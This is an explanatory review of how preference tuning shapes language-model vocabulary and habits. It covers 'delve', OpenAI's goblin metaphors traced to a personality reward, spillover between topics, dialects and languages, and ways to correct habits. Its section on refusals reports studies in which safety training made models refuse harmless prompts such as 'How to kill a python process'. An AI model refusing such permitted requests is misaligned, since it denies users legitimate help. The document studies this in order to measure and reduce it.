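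Juzek and Ward tested the claim about regional English with the International Corpus of English, which has collections from many countries. They found no variety of English in which the 21 words were especially common. This is a weak test for a rare word, because most of the collections have only about a million words. In PubMed abstracts from 2020, "delve" and its other forms appeared about once per million words. If Nigerians used the word at five times that rate, a million-word collection would contain only about five examples.

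The rater experiments don't support the claim either. The Indian participants preferred abstracts without "delve", and the mostly African group never saw the word because the researchers had removed it. Their slight preference for other overused words doesn't show that region matters, because the researchers had no comparison group from elsewhere.

Age and working conditions could also explain such a preference. Raters tend to be young, and nearly all the overused words were already becoming more common before chatbots. To separate these explanations, researchers could show the same pairs to people of similar ages in Nigeria, Kenya, Britain and the United States, and vary how much time they have. There is no direct evidence yet for the regional explanation for "delve."

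### How a slight preference can grow

The 52.4%, if accurate, can be large enough to matter. Under the Bradley–Terry model, it corresponds to a reward gap of ln(0.524/0.476), or about 0.096. The ideal solution of the RLHF objective multiplies the odds of a word-rich answer over a word-poor one by e^(0.096/β), which is about 2.6 when β is 0.1 and 6.8 when β is 0.05.

| Share of word-rich answers before tuning | After tuning, β = 0.1 | After tuning, β = 0.05 |
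|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.6% | 6.5% |
| 20% | 40% | 63% |
| 50% | 72% | 87% |

The calculation rests on several assumptions:

- The reward model learns exactly the gap that the raters' choices imply, and the developer doesn't rescale its scores.
- The gap is the same for every prompt, and the two kinds of answer otherwise earn the same reward.
- Training reaches the ideal solution, which real training only approximates.
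- Raters of ordinary answers have the same preference as participants who compared abstracts chosen for their large differences in vocabulary.

The exponential magnifies uncertainty as well as preference. At β = 0.1, the interval of 49.3% to 55.5% gives a factor between 0.76, a slight decrease, and about 9. The calculation shows only that a preference too weak for a rater to notice could have a visible effect.

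Other causes are also possible. "Underscore" became 29 times as frequent in the Llama comparison. With a gap of 0.096, β would have to be about 0.03 for the odds to increase that much. The increase is for a single word and the gap is for a bundle, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but the difference is a reason to look for a stronger preference or a contribution from SFT.

### Retraining with one thing changed

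Only retraining a model can test whether a suspected cause produces the change, and none of the vocabulary studies above did this. Juzek and colleagues propose adding controlled amounts of a bias during training and checking whether it appears in the model's output. The earlier training run on pairs in which the more concise response was preferred was a simple version of this experiment for length.

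To test whether the preference labels favour a word, the auditor could start three runs from the same SFT checkpoint. The first would use the original pairs. The second would use the same pairs, but with enough labels reversed to make the word equally common in preferred and rejected answers. Reversing labels also changes what the model learns about quality, so the third would reverse the same number of labels in pairs where both answers use the word equally often. If the word became more common in the first and third runs but not in the second, the labels would be the likely cause.

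To test the effect of the prompts, the auditor would vary only the mix of prompts, for example by replacing half of the travel questions with questions about health. The method of generating and labelling answers, the number of pairs, β and the length of training should stay the same. Each mix needs several runs with different random seeds, because two models trained on identical data can differ in how often they use a rare word. The auditor should then test all the models on prompts from both subjects and on others that appeared in neither mix.

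## A habit that spread beyond the prompts where it was rewarded

OpenAI is the only frontier developer that has published a detailed account of tracing a vocabulary habit to a reward. On 29 April 2026, it reported that its chat models had started to put goblins, gremlins and other creatures into metaphors on unrelated subjects. Mother Jones' *Sam Altman’s ChatGPT Couldn’t Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) quotes an example in which ovens are "filthy little goblins". OpenAI concluded that the habit came from training for an optional ChatGPT personality called "Nerdy" and spread to replies to users who had never chosen it.

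### First signs

After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked to include them in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

The report doesn't give the starting rates, so a 175% rise could mean an increase from 4 uses per million words to 11, which few readers would notice. The company did not find the level alarming at the time. The figures come from live traffic, where users and their questions change along with the model, so part of the rise could reflect changes in what people asked about.

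The habit is probably older than GPT-5.1. Gizmodo's *The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us* reports that some users had noticed it for at least a year. Ace Linguist's *The Gremlins and Goblins in ChatGPT* (2026), a linguistics blog post, dates the first "gremlin" in the blogger's own chats to November 2024, with GPT-4o, and the first "goblin" to March 2025. We can't tell from one person's chats how common the words were, but an earlier model was already using them. A reward can only strengthen words that a model sometimes writes, so the Nerdy training may have amplified an existing habit. The blogger guesses that the usage came from Tumblr and Reddit, where people call themselves goblins and gremlins.

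### How much of the habit came from one personality

GPT-5.4 brought a larger increase in March 2026, and this time OpenAI broke the traffic down by personality. Each personality had its own system prompt, standing instructions that the model reads before the user's message. The Nerdy prompt described a "nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor" and told the model to undercut pretension with playful language. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin".

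Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", about 27 times an even share. The other 97.5% of responses contained the remaining 33.3% of mentions, so "goblin" was about 78 times as frequent per response under Nerdy as elsewhere.

The prompt may explain only part of that gap. One response can contain several mentions, Nerdy responses may have been longer, and people who choose a nerdy mentor may ask more questions about fantasy games. To isolate the prompt's effect, an auditor would have to send the same questions with and without the prompt.

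OpenAI argued that a general internet trend would have spread more evenly across personalities. But a prompt asking for playful language could produce creature metaphors even if training had never rewarded them, so the company had to examine its training rewards to find out whether training was responsible.

### The reward audit

The researchers used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to examine answers that the model had written during reinforcement learning. They compared the rewards for answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with the rewards for answers to the same task that contained neither. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it favoured answers with either word in 76.2% of the audited datasets.

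This percentage is a share of datasets and doesn't measure how strongly the reward favoured the words in each one. OpenAI doesn't say how many datasets there were, but 21 is the smallest number that gives 76.2% (16 of 21). If there were 21 independent datasets and the reward neither favoured nor penalised the words, a split at least that uneven would occur about 3% of the time. The pattern is therefore unlikely to be chance, but outsiders can't estimate the size of the effect without the reward differences and the number of answers behind them.

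The comparison also doesn't show that the reward favoured the words themselves. An answer that mentions a goblin is probably more playful in other ways, and the reward was meant to encourage playfulness. Scoring pairs of answers that differ only in whether they use "goblin" or "nuisance" would separate the two explanations. Under either one, training would make the word more common, as with "crucial" in the earlier example about thorough answers.

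It is also unclear how closely the case resembles ordinary preference tuning. Mother Jones describes the rewards as rankings by human evaluators, but OpenAI's report refers only to a "reward signal" and doesn't specify whether people, a model or a rule supplied it. The case is direct evidence about reinforcement learning with a reward for style, but it doesn't show that human raters liked goblins.

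### Growth with and without the Nerdy prompt

OpenAI then tracked how often the words appeared during training in samples with and without the Nerdy prompt. The reward applied only to samples with the prompt, but as mentions increased in those samples, they increased by "nearly the same relative proportion" in samples without it.

To see why this points to a shared change, suppose the model mentions goblins in 780 of every 100,000 answers with the Nerdy prompt and in 10 of every 100,000 without it. The table shows three ways training could raise the 780 to about 2,300.

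| | With the Nerdy prompt | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 780 | 10 |
| The word's logit rises by 1.1 everywhere | 2,300 | 30 |
| The logit rises only with the Nerdy prompt | 2,300 | 10 |
| Both groups gain the same number of mentions | 2,300 | 1,530 |

For a rare word, adding a fixed amount to the logit multiplies the probability by nearly the same factor whatever the starting rate. A logit increase of 1.1 roughly triples both rates here, although it adds 1,520 mentions to one group and only 20 to the other. We would therefore expect both rates to grow in equal proportion if training changed something the model uses for both kinds of prompt.

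The tracking doesn't prove that the Nerdy reward raised both rates, because another part of the same training could have done so. A second run without that reward would test this, but OpenAI doesn't report one. The tracked samples also come from training, so mentions may not have grown as evenly in ChatGPT's live traffic.

### The feedback loop and GPT-5.5

A model's own answers can carry a habit into later training. OpenAI describes a loop in which a reward for playful style favours some answers that happen to contain a creature word, so the model writes the word more often during reinforcement learning. Developers then use some of those answers as SFT examples, which makes the model even more likely to use the word.

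During SFT, the model learns to imitate whole answers, so it can pick up a word without being rewarded for it. If developers kept a Nerdy answer that mentioned goblins but dropped the Nerdy prompt, the example would teach the model to mention goblins when answering ordinary questions. OpenAI doesn't say which prompts its examples used. The habit can also build up over successive models. If each round of reinforcement learning doubled a word's rate and SFT passed the full increase on to the next model, the rate would be eight times as high after three rounds.

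GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it used the creature words more than GPT-5.4 did, even when the comparison left out Nerdy responses. Its training had started before OpenAI found the cause, and a search of its SFT data found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". Those examples are a plausible source of the habit. But GPT-5.5 could have been trained with a reward for the Nerdy personality even though it never launched with it, and the report doesn't say whether it was.

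A quick outside test can easily miss such a habit. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* describes a test, run shortly before OpenAI's report appeared, that asked five GPT models ten times each what they would want to discuss about fantasy and adventure. GPT-5.5 never mentioned goblins, but zero in ten is compatible with a true rate as high as 26%. When asked for a favourite word that starts with "g" and ends with "n", GPT-5.2 chose "goblin" eight times out of ten and GPT-5.5 never did, although OpenAI reports that the habit grew over successive releases. However, naming a word is a different task from choosing a metaphor. The author first read the results as evidence against RLHF as the cause, then conceded the point when OpenAI published its findings.

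Ace Linguist never saw the creatures in Codex and suspects that casual conversation triggers them. An auditor looking for such a habit should therefore collect many answers to both casual and formal questions.

### Direct spillover or reused answers

The Nerdy reward could have changed answers to other prompts directly, through shared weights, or indirectly, if developers reused Nerdy answers containing the word as training data. The tracked samples support a direct effect if they came from a single reinforcement learning run with no supervised fine-tuning (SFT) in between, but OpenAI doesn't say whether they did. GPT-5.5's SFT data shows that reuse was possible. Both could have contributed, and the published figures aren't enough to separate their effects.

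Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, independently tested whether a habit trained under one system prompt spreads to others. They had Qwen3-4B, a small open model, answer 10,000 user questions with an instruction to always mention a goblin, and kept the answers that did. They then used supervised fine-tuning to teach small models the habit under different system prompts. When the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", Qwen3-4B mentioned goblins in 56.0% of answers under that prompt and 39.4% under others. When it was the opening sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt, the habit spread less, and the rate was 61.9 percentage points higher under the training prompt than under others.

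They also tested whether earlier training changes how far the habit spreads. The table shows the share of answers that mention a goblin, averaged over three persona prompts.

| Goblin training | Under the persona prompt | Under other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Without a system prompt only | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| With the persona prompt only | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| Without a system prompt, then with the persona prompt | 72.8% | 68.0% |

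Persona training had little visible effect on answers under other prompts when the model started without the habit of mentioning goblins. When the model had already learned to mention them without a system prompt, the same training raised the rate under other prompts from 46.4% to 68.0%. Reuse and direct spillover may therefore reinforce each other. If the model learns a word under ordinary prompts from reused answers, the effect of later rewarding that word under a special prompt may spread further.

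The 0.4% may not be negligible. Zhao and colleagues don't give the original rate, but if the original model mentioned goblins in only 0.01% of its answers, 0.4% would be a 40-fold increase. In a product with millions of users, mentions of goblins in four of every thousand answers would also be easy to notice.

According to Zhao and colleagues, a habit spreads more widely when the training prompt puts the model in a state close to its default one. Across 15 training prompts and four habits, they compared the model's internal activity under each prompt with its activity without a system prompt. The larger the difference before training, the more the habit tended to stay confined to its training prompt, with an average correlation of 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B. An auditor with access to a model's weights could use this measure to decide which training prompts to check first,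 although the researchers caution that it can't predict how far a particular habit will spread.

The goblin experiment used supervised fine-tuning on answers that all contained the word "goblin". OpenAI's models learned from a reward that only tended to favour the word, so we can't tell from the experiment which route mattered more in ChatGPT.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions of goblins in GPT-5.4 Thinking fell. The earlier traffic figures imply a fall of about 66% if Nerdy users moved to other personalities and saw goblins at the rate found there. Retiring the personality removed the prompt that most often brought out the word, but it didn't change the model's weights.

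The company removed the reward that favoured creature words and filtered out training data containing them. The search of GPT-5.5's SFT data had found further tics involving raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, but most uses of "frog" were legitimate, so filtering out every animal name would have removed useful answers about real frogs.

Because these changes came too late for GPT-5.5, OpenAI added an instruction to Codex not to mention goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant. According to Gizmodo, the instruction appeared twice in the prompt. LMArena, which did not use the instruction, confirmed the habit in its own traffic, according to *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*. OpenAI also published a command that removes the instruction from Codex, which lets users compare the model's answers with and without it.

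The report gives no figures for how well removing the reward or filtering the data worked. Since the company made both changes, a lower rate of creature words in a later model wouldn't show how much each change helped.

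## Testing topics and languages the training prompts left out

Listing the topics in the training prompts can show that one is missing, but not how preference tuning changed the model's answers on it. The most direct way to find out is to tune one model with the topic and another without it, then compare their answers. Most researchers have instead trained a model on one subject and tested it on another, or compared models that developers had already released. They have mostly measured the quality of the answers, not their vocabulary or topics.

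### What can happen on a missing topic

A habit that a model learns from preference data on some topics may spread to topics the data left out, because the same weights produce answers on both. For example, if raters liked cheerful endings in travel advice, the model may start to end its advice on chest pain cheerfully too, even if the data contained no questions about health.

Alternatively, tuning may leave the health answers mostly unchanged, so they keep any faults that raters would have corrected while answers on other subjects improve.

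RLHF uses one set of prompts to collect raters' comparisons and another to train the language model. If health questions appear only in the second set, the reward model scores health answers using what it learned from other topics, such as travel or coding. Training then rewards traits that nobody rated in answers about health. Ordinary DPO doesn't have this problem because it trains only on labelled pairs.

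More than one of these can happen at once. Cheerful endings may spread to health answers while their accuracy falls behind.

### Training with and without one topic

The auditor trains two models from the same SFT checkpoint, one on all the preference data and the other on that data without the health prompts. Everything else about the training stays the same. The auditor then asks both models and the starting checkpoint the same health questions.

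Suppose a word appears 10 times per million words in the starting checkpoint's health answers, 40 times after full training, and 30 times after training without health. Full training added 30 uses per million, and training without health added 20, so two thirds of the rise came from other prompts:

share from other prompts = (rate without the topic − starting rate) / (rate after full training − starting rate)

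The same three measurements can also show other patterns.

| Before tuning | Full training | Without the topic | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | 30 | Most of the rise spread from other prompts |
| 10 | 40 | 10 | The word rose only because of the health prompts |
| 10 | 40 | 40 | The health prompts made no difference |
| 10 | 20 | 40 | Other prompts raised the word, and the health prompts held it down |

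Rates of 10, 20 and 40 are the most worrying pattern because they suggest that raters would have discouraged the word in health answers if they had seen any. The formula gives a share of 300% for these rates, so reporting all three is better than reporting the share alone.

The two-thirds figure also depends on how we measure the rise. On the logit scale, training without the health prompts produced 79% of it (ln 3 divided by ln 4). The effects of different prompts can also overlap. Training on the health prompts alone might also raise the word's frequency to 30, so each group of prompts could account for two thirds of the rise by itself. A third model, trained only on the health prompts, would reveal such an overlap.

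Removing the health prompts makes the dataset smaller, which can change the result for reasons unrelated to the topic. To see how much size matters, the developer can do another run that keeps the health prompts and removes an equal number of other prompts at random.

This test covers only preference tuning. If the SFT data included health questions, both models have already learned from them, so testing the topic's absence from all of post-training requires removing it from the SFT data too. If the data never contained a topic, a developer can either collect some preference pairs on it and add them for the full run, or remove a similar topic as a stand-in.

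### Checking what the reward model does with unrated topics

With RLHF, a third run can separate spillover from the reward model's untested judgments. In that run, the developer removes health from the raters' comparisons but keeps it in the prompts used to train the language model. The table gives invented rates for a word that starts at 10 per million.

| Health in the raters' comparisons | Health in the language model's training prompts | Rate in health answers |
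|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 40 |
| No | No | 30 |
| No | Yes | 70 |

The runs that end at 30 and 70 use the same reward model, which was trained without any ratings of health answers. They differ only in whether the reward model scored health answers during tuning, so its scores account for the increase from 30 to 70. If the reward model had been trained on ratings of health answers, the rate would have been 40.

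A reward model can judge quality quite well on unfamiliar prompts. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, trained one on people's choices between summaries of Reddit posts. It predicted 75.8% of choices on new Reddit comparisons and 71.6% on news summaries. Agreement between people also fell, from about 70% on Reddit to about 66% on news, so the reward model lost little accuracy by moving to news. But a reward model can predict most choices correctly and still favour a particular word for no good reason.

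### Repeated runs and near-duplicate prompts

Suppose three full runs with different random seeds give rates of 36, 40 and 44, and three runs without health prompts give 22, 30 and 38. The averages are still 40 and 30, but the runs vary so much that the difference between the averages could be luck. The rise from the starting rate of 10 is more certain, since all six runs show it.

Kirk and colleagues found that changing the random seed made little difference in SFT and RLHF but mattered when they trained reward models. An RLHF test should therefore use a newly trained reward model for each repeat. They measured overall performance, though, and the use of rare words may vary more between seeds.

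The measurements also need a lot of text. Distinguishing 30 uses per million words from 40 takes about 5.5 million words per model, by the formula used earlier for comparing two models. That is about 24,000 answers of 230 words, all on the topic the training prompts left out. Even with that much text from all three models, the 95% interval for the two-thirds share runs from about 47% to 86%, and this doesn't account for differences between training runs.

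The removal will probably miss some prompts on the topic. A classifier that finds 70% of the relevant prompts, as LMArena's newer one did for instruction following, leaves the other 30% in the data. The developer can look for missed prompts by comparing each test question's embedding with those of the remaining prompts and reading the closest matches. Searching the answers also helps, because a question about marathon training may have been labelled as sport even though both of its answers discuss heart disease.

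In one experiment, Kirk and colleagues trained models only on posts from r/relationships, a Reddit forum that supplied about 60% of the data, and tested them on posts from all the other forums. The SFT models' quality hardly dropped. But the other forums included r/relationship_advice, r/dating_advice and r/BreakUps, so many of the supposedly unfamiliar posts may have closely resembled the training posts.

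### Improvements that carry over to unfamiliar prompts

Much of what a model learns in preference tuning carries over to prompts unlike those used in training. Kirk and colleagues compared SFT and RLHF versions of LLaMA 7B, an early Meta model, with GPT-4 as the judge. After training on Reddit posts, the RLHF version wrote better summaries than the SFT version on both Reddit and news, and the quality of both versions' summaries fell by about the same amount on news. In a separate test of instruction following, RLHF performed much better than SFT on requests with several linked steps, which differed more from the training prompts.

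*An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) repeated the Reddit-to-news test with newer models and more training methods. The table shows how often a judge model chose Llama 3.1 8B's summaries over human-written ones.

| Training so far | Reddit posts | News articles | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 45.0% | 16.0% | 29.0 |
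| SFT on Reddit | 59.6% | 36.1% | 23.5 |
| SFT, then DPO, on Reddit | 89.9% | 58.1% | 31.8 |

DPO raised the win rate by 30 points on Reddit and 22 points on news, even though the training data included no comparisons of news summaries. The base model was already 29 points worse on news, so DPO added only about 8 points to the final gap. A difference between two subjects can reflect their difficulty as well as the training data. The leave-one-topic-out test avoids that problem by comparing two models on the same subject.

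Karouzos and colleagues also checked for unwanted carry-over between topics by training models on answers from a Reddit forum for engineers and then testing them on cooking questions. One question was why cooks put vegetables under a roasting turkey. The base model's answer was that they flavour the gravy. The answer from the model tuned with DPO on engineering answers was about how loose fat causes smoke and can start a fire. The researchers describe this as an engineering persona carried over to cooking.

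To measure how far the engineering style had spread, they told a second judge to penalize answers in the wrong community's style. That judge lowered the engineering-trained model's win rate by 3.8 points after DPO and by 3.0 points after SFT alone, so most of the drop didn't depend on preference tuning. It also lowered the win rate of a model trained on cooking answers with SFT by 3.5 points. The drop therefore doesn't measure engineering style alone, and the evidence that the style spread comes mainly from examples like the turkey.

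### Refusals that spread

Developers want models that learn to refuse some kinds of dangerous requests to refuse other kinds too. Karouzos and colleagues trained models on requests for help with cybercrime and tested them on requests involving violence. Their safety score is the share of answers that OpenAI's moderation tool did not flag. After SFT on cybercrime, the models scored between 39% and 42% on violence, compared with 33% and 48% for the two base models. SFT on cybercrime therefore did not consistently improve safety on violence.

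KTO, a preference-tuning method that learns from answers individually marked as good or bad, worked much better for both models when the researchers applied it directly to the base model. Llama 3.1 8B's violence score rose from 32.9% to 70.5%. The table shows the results for the other model, OLMo 3 7B.

| Training on cybercrime only | Cybercrime score | Violence score |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 35.9% | 48.2% |
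| DPO | 55.2% | 58.1% |
| KTO | 74.5% | 76.5% |

With KTO, OLMo's score on violence rose by 28 points, almost three quarters as much as its score on cybercrime. When SFT on cybercrime came before KTO, the violence score reached only 61.6% for OLMo and 35.5% for Llama. How far refusals spread to other topics can therefore depend on earlier training as well as on the preference prompts.

The same kind of spread is harmful when it makes a model refuse harmless questions. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* gives the example "How to kill a python process", which asks how to stop a computer program. The researchers used SFT to train three models on 20,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 harmful requests paired with refusals. Two of the models resisted more than 90% of harmful requests and the smallest resisted more than 75%, but they also refused over 20% of harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones.

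Refusals of harmful and harmless prompts rose together during training. Using 25 prompts of each kind, the researchers measured how similar two prompts were by how strongly training on one affected the other. Throughout training, harmless prompts that look like harmful ones were much closer to harmful prompts than ordinary prompts were. The probability of refusing even a plain question about how hurricanes form rose temporarily, to about 10% in the early and middle stages.

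All these refusals of harmless prompts came from SFT, so they don't show how often preference tuning has the same effect. DPO can also increase refusals, as reported for Index SLM, so the check is worth repeating after each stage. For a topic missing from the training prompts, the test questions should include both harmful requests and harmless ones that share their vocabulary, because a model that refuses everything would get a perfect score on harmful requests alone.

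### English dialects and languages

*Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024) looked at how post-training affected different groups of users. It compared released checkpoints of nine models built on Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, which are now several generations old.

The test of English dialects used transcripts of a game in which one player gives hints and another guesses a secret word. The models read each transcript up to the correct guess and had to supply the word. The Mistral base model got about 8% right for American, Nigerian and Indian players alike. The table shows how much two SFT versions improved, in percentage points.

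| Model after SFT | American English | Nigerian English | Indian English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral SFT | +29.3 | +20.3 | +15.2 |
| OpenChat 3.5 | +36.3 | +27.9 | +20.3 |

Accuracy rose for every group, but it rose less for Nigerian and Indian English, and the largest gap between dialects grew from about 1 point before post-training to as much as 17.1 points after it. Most of this change happened during SFT. Preference tuning had much smaller effects, although it produced a significant further gain for American English in Zephyr, a model made by applying DPO to Mistral SFT. It is unclear from the results whether the training data lacked the other dialects or the models learned less from them.

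Ryan and colleagues tested Tülu 2, a chat model based on Llama 2, and Zephyr in nine languages on two tasks, multiple-choice reading comprehension and finding the answer to a question in a passage. Tülu's SFT data was meant to be English, but 13.1% of it was in other languages. Zephyr's was 99.9% English. Tülu improved on reading comprehension in all nine languages and on finding answers in six. Zephyr became significantly worse at finding answers in six languages.

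Tülu's roughly 1.3 million examples included 71 in Bengali, and Zephyr's SFT data included none. (The paper gives Tülu's share as 0.000058%, but 71 in 1.3 million is about 0.005%.) Accuracy at finding answers in Bengali fell by 8.2% in Tülu and 9.7% in Zephyr. No model got significantly worse at reading comprehension in any of the languages, so the drop was not a general loss of ability in Bengali.

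Ryan and colleagues attribute these differences to the languages in the SFT data. If they are right, the differences are evidence about SFT rather than preference tuning. The explanation is plausible but untested, since Tülu and Zephyr also had different base models and training examples. Retraining Tülu without its 23,293 Korean examples and comparing the two versions on Korean would test it. The 13.1% also shows why researchers should run language detection before assuming that a language is absent from a dataset.

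### A bias that stayed in the reward model

Ryan and colleagues also examined preference tuning itself, using the reward model for Starling, another chat model based on Mistral. They collected 554 Reddit questions that ask for an opinion about countries, such as which one has the best flag, and filled in each of 181 countries as the answer. On average, the reward model rated the United States above every other country except Morocco. For countries in a 2017 Gallup poll of Americans, its ranking correlated at 0.93 with the public's.

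Starling's own ranking of the countries, based on the probability it gave each answer, was close to that of the Mistral base model and correlated poorly with the reward model's. The researchers suggest that the reward model's ranking had no effect because the prompts used to tune Starling included no questions like these.

The likelihood of an answer also depends on how common the country's name is, so this measure could miss a small change in preference. A stronger test would add country questions to the prompts used to train the language model, keep the reward model the same, and check whether the ranking changed. If it did, a bias that was harmless in Starling could appear in the next model if its developer added travel prompts.

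Opinions did shift on other questions. Ryan and colleagues compared the models' answers to 245 international survey questions with those of people in seven countries. The Llama 2 base model agreed with Americans 0.3 percentage points more than with Jordanians, and the chat version agreed with Americans 4.5 points more. The base model agreed with Nigerians 2.5 points more than with Americans, but the chat version agreed with Americans 3.5 points more than with Nigerians. All the models they tested moved the same way. Meta never released the SFT checkpoint of Llama 2 Chat, so the Llama 2 figures describe post-training as a whole.

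### Similar answers to different questions

A habit may also spread so widely that answers to unrelated questions become similar. Kirk and colleagues tested for this by taking one answer to each of 500 prompts and measuring how much the answers differed. For LLaMA 7B, the answers varied slightly less after RLHF than after SFT. This drop was much smaller than the drop for repeated answers to the same prompt.

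They also used the reward model to pick the highest-scoring of 16 answers from the SFT model, which applies the same preferences without changing any weights. On two of the three measures, these answers were at least as varied as the SFT model's ordinary ones. The loss of variety therefore seems to come from the training, not just from favoring answers the reward model scores highly.

Kirk and colleagues repeated the measurement on OPT, an older family of Meta models in five sizes. The scores are based on embeddings, and a higher score means that answers to different prompts differ more in meaning.

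| | 125M | 350M | 1.3B | 2.7B | 6.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| After RLHF | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.73 |

From these scores, the researchers infer that RLHF models tend to write about certain topics whatever the prompt. That may be true of the smaller models, but the largest, with 6.7B parameters, shows no difference. After RLHF, it scored 0.06 for variety across repeated answers to a single prompt, compared with 0.45 after SFT. It had almost stopped varying its answer to any one question but still gave different answers to different questions.

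The score doesn't identify which topics recur. To find them on a subject the training prompts left out, the auditor can ask the model several hundred questions about it, label the topics in one answer to each, and look for any that keep appearing even though the questions didn't call for them.

### Experiments that change only the prompts

A search found no experiments from 2025 or 2026 that change only the preference prompts and then count words or topics. The closest ones measure quality. *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (2025) describes two preference datasets made with the same SFT version of Llama 3 8B, one from real users' prompts and one from synthetic prompts. Over three runs of each, the real prompts led to higher rewards and win rates on new prompts from real users. Ettinger and colleagues also deliberately varied the mix of prompt domains, but they reported benchmark scores.

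An artificial experiment shows how badly a model can generalize when the prompts change. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) prepared a small model so that reinforcement learning on questions with one label reduced its accuracy to zero on otherwise identical questions with another label.

Karouzos and colleagues came closest to testing wording. They trained Llama 3.1 8B through SFT and then DPO to summarize either Reddit posts or news articles, with a larger teacher model's summaries as the preferred answers. After DPO, the version trained on news won 78.5% of comparisons on news, and the version trained on Reddit won 62.9%. But the two versions were trained on different prompts in both stages, and the gap was already 39 points after SFT, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the preference prompts.

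They also counted a stock pattern that opens with "The article discusses". It appeared in about 10% of news summaries by models trained on the teacher's news summaries, close to the teacher's own 10.5%, but in only 0.2% of news summaries by models trained on Reddit data and 0.2% of those written by people. This comparison can't show whether the teacher's answers or the news prompts caused the difference, because the news-trained models learned from both. Counting the phrase in news summaries by the version trained on the teacher's Reddit summaries would separate the two causes. If the phrase were common there too, the teacher's phrasing would have spread to a kind of prompt that the training left out.

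## Reducing unwanted changes

Developers can remove the cause of an unwanted habit by changing the training data or the reward, as OpenAI tried to do with the creature words, but they then have to train the model again. Blocking a word in the finished model's output works immediately but leaves the cause in place.

### Changing the prompts and answers

When a habit spreads to an underrepresented kind of prompt, a developer can add more prompts of that kind. In the earlier three-prompt example, the word stayed at its original 1% in cooking answers because the training included casual cooking questions where using it lowered the reward. A developer who already has a few such prompts can instead count each one several times. If climate questions make up 1% of the pairs and each counts ten times, their share rises to about 9%. But all ten copies repeat one rater's judgment, so a mistaken label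 also counts ten times.

New prompts help only if the answers being compared differ in the word or topic at issue. In Community Alignment, answers about sustainability probably lost because the topic was irrelevant to the questions. Adding questions about carbon footprints could teach the model when the topic is relevant, but only if some pairs include one answer that discusses it and one that doesn't. Movva and colleagues suggest choosing candidate answers to guard against associations like the one between sustainability and rejection.

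If a trait should have no influence, the developer can instead match the two answers on it, as the Olmo 3 team did with length. Matching removes the direct signal, but it can't undo a tendency that the SFT model already has, and it shrinks the dataset when few pairs match.

### Relabelling and dropping examples

Movva and colleagues tested relabelling on LMArena data, where users often preferred an answer that complied with a toxic request to one that refused it. They took the pairs that showed this contrast most strongly, swapped the preferred and rejected answers in up to 1,000 of them, and trained a reward model with about three billion parameters on the relabelled data. Relabelling raised the model's accuracy on the safety part of RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, from 8.9% to 46.2%. Guessing would score 25%, so training on the original labels had made the model favour unsafe answers.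 Accuracy on the rest of the test, including maths and instruction following, stayed within the margin of error.

The paper's abstract reports a 37% safety gain, which is the difference between the two scores in percentage points. Even after relabelling, the reward model was wrong more than half the time. The experiment tested only the reward model, so it doesn't show how much safer a chat model would become or whether it would start refusing harmless requests.

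Relabelling overrules the people who voted, which is easy to defend for toxic requests but much harder for matters of taste. It can also change which models look best. When Movva and colleagues recalculated LMArena's ranking with the swapped labels, the Elo scores of 16 of 30 models changed by at least 50 points.

Swapping labels is a crude way to reduce a single overused word, because it also teaches the model that the worse answer was better. I expect it would do less damage to keep the labels and replace "crucial" with "important" in enough answers that "crucial" no longer predicts the label. A fixed script is safer for this than a language model, which may add other words that it overuses.

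Dropping the affected examples is simpler, but it can lose most of what the model would learn from the data. Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, measured this loss for SFT in six setups where 95% of the examples showed both a wanted and an unwanted trait. Models trained only on the clean 5% learned much less of the wanted trait than models trained on 20 times as many clean examples. Training longer on that 5% strengthened the wanted trait but substantially lowered answer quality, and in some setups many answers failed a basic validity check.

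### Correcting the reward

If the reward model gives higher scores to answers just for being long or using bold type, the developer can subtract that bonus before training the language model. For example, if the reward model adds 0.1 points for every 100 words regardless of content, subtracting 0.1 points per 100 words cancels the bonus.

The bonus is hard to estimate. If it was really 0.05, the correction overshoots by 0.05 points. With β = 0.1, the ideal solution then cuts the odds of an answer that is 100 words longer by 39%, compared with a shorter answer of equal merit. The exponential that turns a slight preference into a strong habit also amplifies a slight overcorrection. A regression on length is a poor way to estimate the bonus, since longer answers also tend to contain more information. Scoring the same answer with and without padding gives a closer estimate.

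Any such correction is likely to lower the score that training was maximizing. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) points out that, with a KL penalty, making bad outputs rarer lowers the average return (the reward minus the KL penalty) of a model near its optimum. But if the original reward gave too much credit for length, part of that drop is only the loss of undeserved credit. A developer should therefore judge the corrected model by blind comparisons of its answers, not by the old reward.

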